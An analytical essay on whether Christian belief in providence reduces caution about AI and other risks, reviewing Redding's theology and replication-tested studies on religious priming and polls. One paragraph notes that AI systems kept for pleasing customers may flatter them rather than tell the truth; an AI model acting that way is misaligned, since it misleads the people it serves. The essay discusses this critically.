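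A bold theological claim about AI is that a truly intelligent machine would be good. Micah Redding, who directs the Christian Transhumanist Association, argues in *Playing God* that classical Christianity rejects the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any goal could be combined with any level of intelligence. He quotes the theologian David Bentley Hart's view that the better a rational will knows the good, the more it longs for it, and concludes that "intelligence itself is alignment".

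Redding acknowledges that Satan is a problem for this view, since Satan is supposed to be brilliant and evil. He answers that Satan is something like a parasite, not a superintelligence. In Dante's *Inferno*, Satan is a monster who chews on sinners while his beating wings freeze the ice that traps him. Redding calls his answer a kind of consensus among those who have thought about the problem.

Aquinas disagreed, teaching that the fallen angels kept all their natural knowledge and fell through pride, not ignorance. Cutter and Swenson's theodicy likewise requires immensely intelligent angels who freely abandon their duty. The possibility Yudkowsky fears, a mind far cleverer than ours with a bad will, therefore has strong support in the Christian tradition. Hart also denies that computers think, and if he is right, what he says about rational wills does not apply to AI.

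Redding's practical advice rests more on biology than on theology. He borrows Dawkins's point that genes in the same body tend to cooperate because they all reach the next generation by the same route, while a parasite's genes spread by a different one. The physicist David Deutsch argues similarly that ideas spread either by being useful and true or by disabling people's ability to criticise them. Redding concludes that we should draw AI systems into relationships of reason and trust, because any goals we wrote into them would change over the generations.

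This mechanism can also work against us. Companies keep the systems that customers like, and a system can please people by flattering them as well as by telling them the truth. Whether AI systems turn out more like partners or parasites would then depend on what people reward. Redding's advice makes sense only if somebody has to work for a good result, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that intelligence is aligned by nature.

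### Trust in a person and trust in a process

Few of these religious thinkers predict that AI will go well. The promise of providence is narrower and, if true, far more important. Aquinas wrote that God prevents whatever would stop the just from being saved in the end. He mentioned the patience of martyrs in the same discussion, so he plainly did not think that God keeps the just alive. For a similar reason, Rabbi Jacob read the promise of long life as referring to the world to come.

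Believers in providence trust a person, and it is reasonable to rely on a person's promise if we have good grounds for thinking that he made it, is honest and can keep it. AI optimists mostly trust a process, such as competition, research or step-by-step testing. Because a process cannot make promises, the only good reason to rely on it is evidence that it produces good results, and anyone who relies on it should stop if the results turn bad.

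A believer whose hope concerns a final end can keep it after a disaster, because she never expected God to prevent every disaster. Her hope is therefore much harder to refute than a forecast about AI, but she also cannot use it as a forecast. If she argues that a model must be safe to release because God is in charge, she is claiming a promise about results that neither Aquinas nor Calvin thought God had made.

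Accelerationists who put their faith in the "will of the universe" mistakenly treat a process as though it were a person who meant us well. A Christian trusts a God who she believes knows and loves her. Thermodynamics can't know or love anyone, so these accelerationists have no promise that humans will be included if intelligence spreads to the stars.

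## Whether belief in divine protection reduces caution

Calvin, the rabbis of the Talmud and the Islamic saying about the camel all warn believers not to let trust in God make them careless. But someone who feels that God is looking after her might still drive faster or worry less about a new technology. Psychologists have tested for this effect in experiments, and pollsters have collected relevant data.

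These studies concern only how belief in divine protection affects behaviour. How carefully churchgoers drive is not evidence about whether God exists or protects anyone, or about whether Calvin approved of reckless driving.

### Reminders of God and risk taking

Kupor, Laurin and Levav (2015) reported in *Anticipating divine protection?* that reminders of God make people more willing to take risks, as long as the risks are not immoral. In their first experiment, 61 adults unscrambled sentences, and half of them were given some sentences with religious words such as "spirit" and "divine". Everyone then rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to do each of 40 risky things. Those who had seen the religious words averaged 2.61, and the others averaged 2.32. In a second experiment, 202 people described a recreational risk they had been considering. Those who had seen religious words thought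 they were more likely to take it within a month.

The most realistic test used advertisements that a social network displayed about 452,000 times. An advertisement for skydiving drew more clicks when it began "God knows what you're missing!" than when it began "You don't know what you're missing!" Mentioning God reduced clicks on an advertisement that offered to teach people how to bribe, and made no difference to clicks on one for video games.

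In another experiment, participants pumped up a virtual balloon for money until it burst and they lost their winnings. Those who had first read a paragraph about God felt more negatively towards him than those who had read about something else. Kupor and her colleagues inferred that the paragraph had led people to expect protection, and that they felt let down when it did not come.

In the early experiments, participants' belief in God made no detectable difference to the effect. This fits the explanation badly, because people who think God does not exist have little reason to expect his protection. Kupor and her colleagues suspected that a yes-or-no question about belief was too crude. In a later experiment with 98 people, they found the effect only among those who saw God as a reliable source of security.

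Gervais and colleagues (2020), in *Do Religious Primes Increase Risk Taking?*, repeated the first two experiments with far more people. They preregistered the work, publishing their plan before they collected data, and two of the original authors helped them match the procedure. They found no significant effect in either experiment, and in the second the difference was slightly in the opposite direction. Participants made the usual mistakes on a well-known reasoning puzzle, so inattention is unlikely to explain the failure. Across all four experiments, they calculated that the results were about 11 times as probable if the reminders had no effect as they were under a standard alternative hypothesis. FORRT's *Anticipating Divine Protection?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a second failed replication, by Boyce and colleagues (2023).

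Kristin Laurin, who co-wrote the original paper, then tested the idea again with Cindel White and Chloe Dean. They thought that unscrambling sentences had been too weak a reminder of God. Nautilus' *Thinking About God May Encourage Risk-Taking* describes how they asked 631 American Christians to write about a risk they had considered taking and rate how willing they were to take it. Half were instructed to think about God's influence over events in their lives before giving their rating, and they were somewhat more willing than the others. The abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Leap of Faith*, gives the effect as 0.28 and reports that it was consistent across career, recreational and social risks.

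The last column of this table gives each effect as Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers:

| Experiment | Participants | Reminder of God | Effect on willingness to take risks (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kupor and colleagues, first | 61 | Scrambled sentences | 0.57 |
| Kupor and colleagues, second | 202 | Scrambled sentences | 0.32 |
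| Gervais and colleagues, repeat of the first | 556 | Scrambled sentences | 0.14 (not significant) |
| Gervais and colleagues, repeat of the second | 548 | Scrambled sentences | −0.11 (not significant) |
| White, Dean and Laurin | 631 | Direct instruction to think about God | 0.28 |

An effect of 0.28 is small. If the answers follow a bell curve and we randomly pick one person who had thought about God and one who had not, the first would be more willing to take the risk about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect.

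White's experiment is the best of these, but the comparison group was given nothing comforting to think about, so thinking about a loving family or a large savings account might have had the same effect. Participants might also have guessed what the researchers wanted, though when White asked them to guess the aim, over 90 per cent of the guesses had nothing to do with God or religion. York University (2023), where White works, adds that her findings do not show whether religious people take more risks than other people do.

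Taking a risk is also different from being careless. One of White's examples of risk, moving to a new place for a job, may be very sensible. A skydiver who trusts God can still check her parachute, and under the teachings on prudence she should. The experiments mostly measured whether people would take a risk, and rarely whether they would take precautions. One exception is a question in Kupor's work about riding a motorcycle without a helmet, but she and her colleagues combined the answers with those about camping and skiing.

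### Thinking about God and taking advice from AI

*Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making* (Karataş and Cutright, 2023) reports eight preregistered experiments with 2,462 participants in all. People who had been thinking about God were more willing to consider an AI system's recommendations, and relied less on human ones, when choosing things like food, mutual funds and dental procedures. The paper also reports supporting data on the use of robo-advisors, programs that give financial advice, among 53,563 people in 21 countries.

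They propose that thinking about God makes people feel small, which reminds them that humans make mistakes, so people rely less on human advisers. This mechanism does not involve protection. They also tested whether people accept AI because it seems mysterious in the way God does, and found no support for that.

If this is right, a religious person might favour handing decisions to superintelligent AI out of humility about people rather than trust in AI. But the same humility could just as well lead her to distrust AI, because fallible people build it.

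The experimental evidence has not held up well. In *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024) repeated the five online experiments, following the original procedures closely. They found effects statistically no different from zero, and FORRT records the replication as failed. They did not repeat the other three experiments, and they could not say why their results differed from the originals.

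In *Reply to Moore et al*, Karataş and Cutright (2024) wrote that the effect may depend on whether participants follow the instruction to think about God and on what they already thought of AI. Either is possible, and White's success with a more direct instruction gives some support to the first. But they identified these conditions after a failed replication, so each needs testing in a new experiment. Until someone does that, it would be unwise to rely on the original finding.

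Survey results in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) are consistent with Karataş and Cutright's findings. The researchers questioned 695 Americans in two preregistered studies in 2025. People who prayed and attended services more often also asked AI chatbots for moral advice more often. The correlations were 0.31 and 0.33, so religious practice accounted for about a tenth of the variation in how often people asked. The link remained after the researchers controlled for age, education, income, social status and politics.

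Most of the link seems to come from a general habit of asking for advice. Religious participants also consulted a range of non-religious, non-AI sources more often, and in the first study this habit could account for about 81 per cent of the association. Some of that may come from the questionnaire, because anyone who tends to tick high numbers will appear to consult everybody. Seeing chatbots as moral authorities played a smaller part. Zheng and colleagues did not ask whether people felt God would protect them from bad advice, and a person who asks a chatbot, her sister and a colleague the same question may well be more careful than someone who asks nobody.

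### Belief that God controls the climate

Climate change is the best-studied case of a possible link between trust in God and concern about a danger to everyone. In April 2022 the Pew Research Center surveyed more than 10,000 American adults and found that highly religious people were much less concerned about global warming than others. Some of the unconcerned gave God's control of the climate as a reason. But Pew concluded that political party, not religion, is the main influence on Americans' views of the climate.

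An example with invented numbers shows how party could produce the whole difference. Suppose that 80 per cent of the people who think God controls the climate are Republicans and 20 per cent are Democrats, and that the proportions are reversed among everyone else. Suppose too that 30 per cent of Republicans and 80 per cent of Democrats worry about the climate, whatever they believe about God. Then the share of believers in divine control who worry is

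(0.8 × 30) + (0.2 × 80) = 40 per cent,

and the share of the others is

(0.2 × 30) + (0.8 × 80) = 70 per cent.

The gap is 30 points, although the belief itself has made no difference to anybody.

White evangelicals in the United States, who mostly vote Republican, are among the least concerned religious groups. Black Protestants are also very religious, but they mostly vote Democratic and are much more concerned. This rough comparison suggests that religious devotion alone does not make people complacent.

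Statistical controls for politics can also remove part of the effect of religious belief. If a woman joins the Republican Party partly because her church has taught her that God, not government, looks after the world, some of the difference between the parties is an effect of beliefs like hers. Controlling for party would hide that effect, but without the control, every other difference between the parties would be attributed to religion.

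In a 2013 paper, the political scientists David Barker and David Bearce used an American survey from 2007 to study a related belief, that Jesus will return. They reasoned that people who expect the world to end have less reason to protect its distant future. The belief was associated with an almost 20 per cent lower probability of strongly supporting government action on climate change, or about 12 per cent lower after they controlled for party, ideology and distrust of the media. Those factors therefore accounted for a good part of the link. The rest may be an effect of the belief or of something else they did not measure.

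In 2021, Kimin Eom and colleagues found that accepting the reality of climate change increased support for action less among religious people than among others, and that belief in a controlling God helped to explain the difference. This effect is more worrying than simple disbelief because more information about the danger would not remove it. A believer might accept every fact about a dangerous AI system and still see less need to act.

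### What polls show about religion and AI

Few polls from 2025 and 2026 break down concern about AI by religion, and even fewer break down support for slowing it. Most of the prominent poll results are for the whole public. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*, 52 per cent of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in June 2026, up from 37 per cent in 2021. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, adds that eight in ten want the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority.

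The overall figure limits how complacent Christians can be, since 64 per cent of American adults think AI is developing too fast and about 62 per cent are Christians. Even if all of the other 38 per cent thought so, the remaining 26 points would have to come from Christians, which is about 42 per cent of them. The true share is probably higher, since it is unlikely that all non-Christians agree.

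*Christians View AI as a Gift—and a Threat*, published by the Christian polling firm Barna, draws on a survey of 1,514 adults in November 2025. It reports that 62 per cent of practising Christians think AI is making the world a better place, compared with 53 per cent of all adults. But 57 per cent of practising Christians also call AI a threat, the same as the national figure. We would expect their figure to be lower if trust in God simply made danger seem smaller.

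Only 19 per cent of practising Christians score high on both opportunity and risk, so Barna's conclusion that the same people hold both views is true of only some of them. Among Americans with no faith, the figure is 7 per cent. Young adults also score high on both more often than older people do, and the published comparison between Christians and people with no faith does not control for age or politics.

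Protestant pastors are more worried about AI than their congregations are. In a separate Barna survey of 442 of them, 72 per cent called AI a threat. Pastors presumably think about providence more than most people do, so this is weak evidence against the idea that the doctrine makes people complacent, although pastors also differ from churchgoers in age, education and work. Christianity Daily reports that 61 per cent of Protestant churchgoers in a Lifeway Research survey were concerned about AI's role in Christianity, but someone could share that concern without expecting AI to harm the public.

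*God or the Machine?* (2026) reports a nationally representative survey of 1,021 Chileans and a survey of 411 religious Americans. In both countries, people who were more religious had more negative attitudes to AI, rather than more complacent ones. One possible reason the researchers examined is an aversion to "playing God", the feeling that people should not interfere with nature in certain ways.

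This conflicts less with Zheng's result than it seems to, because a person can fear what AI will do to society and still ask a chatbot how to apologise to a friend. It also shows why comparing religious people with everyone else cannot settle whether belief in divine protection reduces caution. A Christian may feel safer because God is watching over her and more alarmed because she thinks engineers are usurping his role. If the two feelings are equally strong, a pollster will find no difference between her and an atheist, even though her religion is affecting her judgement in two opposite ways.

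A better survey would ask people directly whether they think God would prevent AI from destroying humanity, and whether they want governments to slow its development. White's method could also work here, with half the participants thinking about God's influence before they answer. Fortune describes concern about AI's effect on jobs as bipartisan, so party may distort a survey done now less than it distorts climate surveys.

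### Whether confidence in progress has the same effect

Researchers have tested secular confidence in progress much less often, but at least one set of experiments comes close to doing so. In work published in 2014, the Dutch psychologists Marijn Meijers and Bastiaan Rutjens had some participants read that science was advancing rapidly and would soon bring environmental problems under control, while others read a text that questioned such progress. Those who read the hopeful text were less inclined to behave in environmentally friendly ways. Meijers and Rutjens explained that faith in science made the world seem orderly, so people felt less need to act themselves.

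This explanation closely resembles the one Kupor and her colleagues gave for reminders of God, with science as the protector. It deserves the same suspicion until someone repeats the work on the scale of Gervais's replications. The studies also differ in that reading that scientists will soon solve a problem gives a participant a reason, good or bad, to think her own effort matters less, whereas being told to think about God gives her no new information about the risk.

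No comparable experiment seems to have tested optimists about AI. Researchers could ask half of a group of technology enthusiasts to think about how well earlier inventions turned out, then ask everyone how much safety testing a powerful new model needs before release. If the first half asked for less testing, trust in progress would have reduced their caution, as critics of religion suspect trust in God does.
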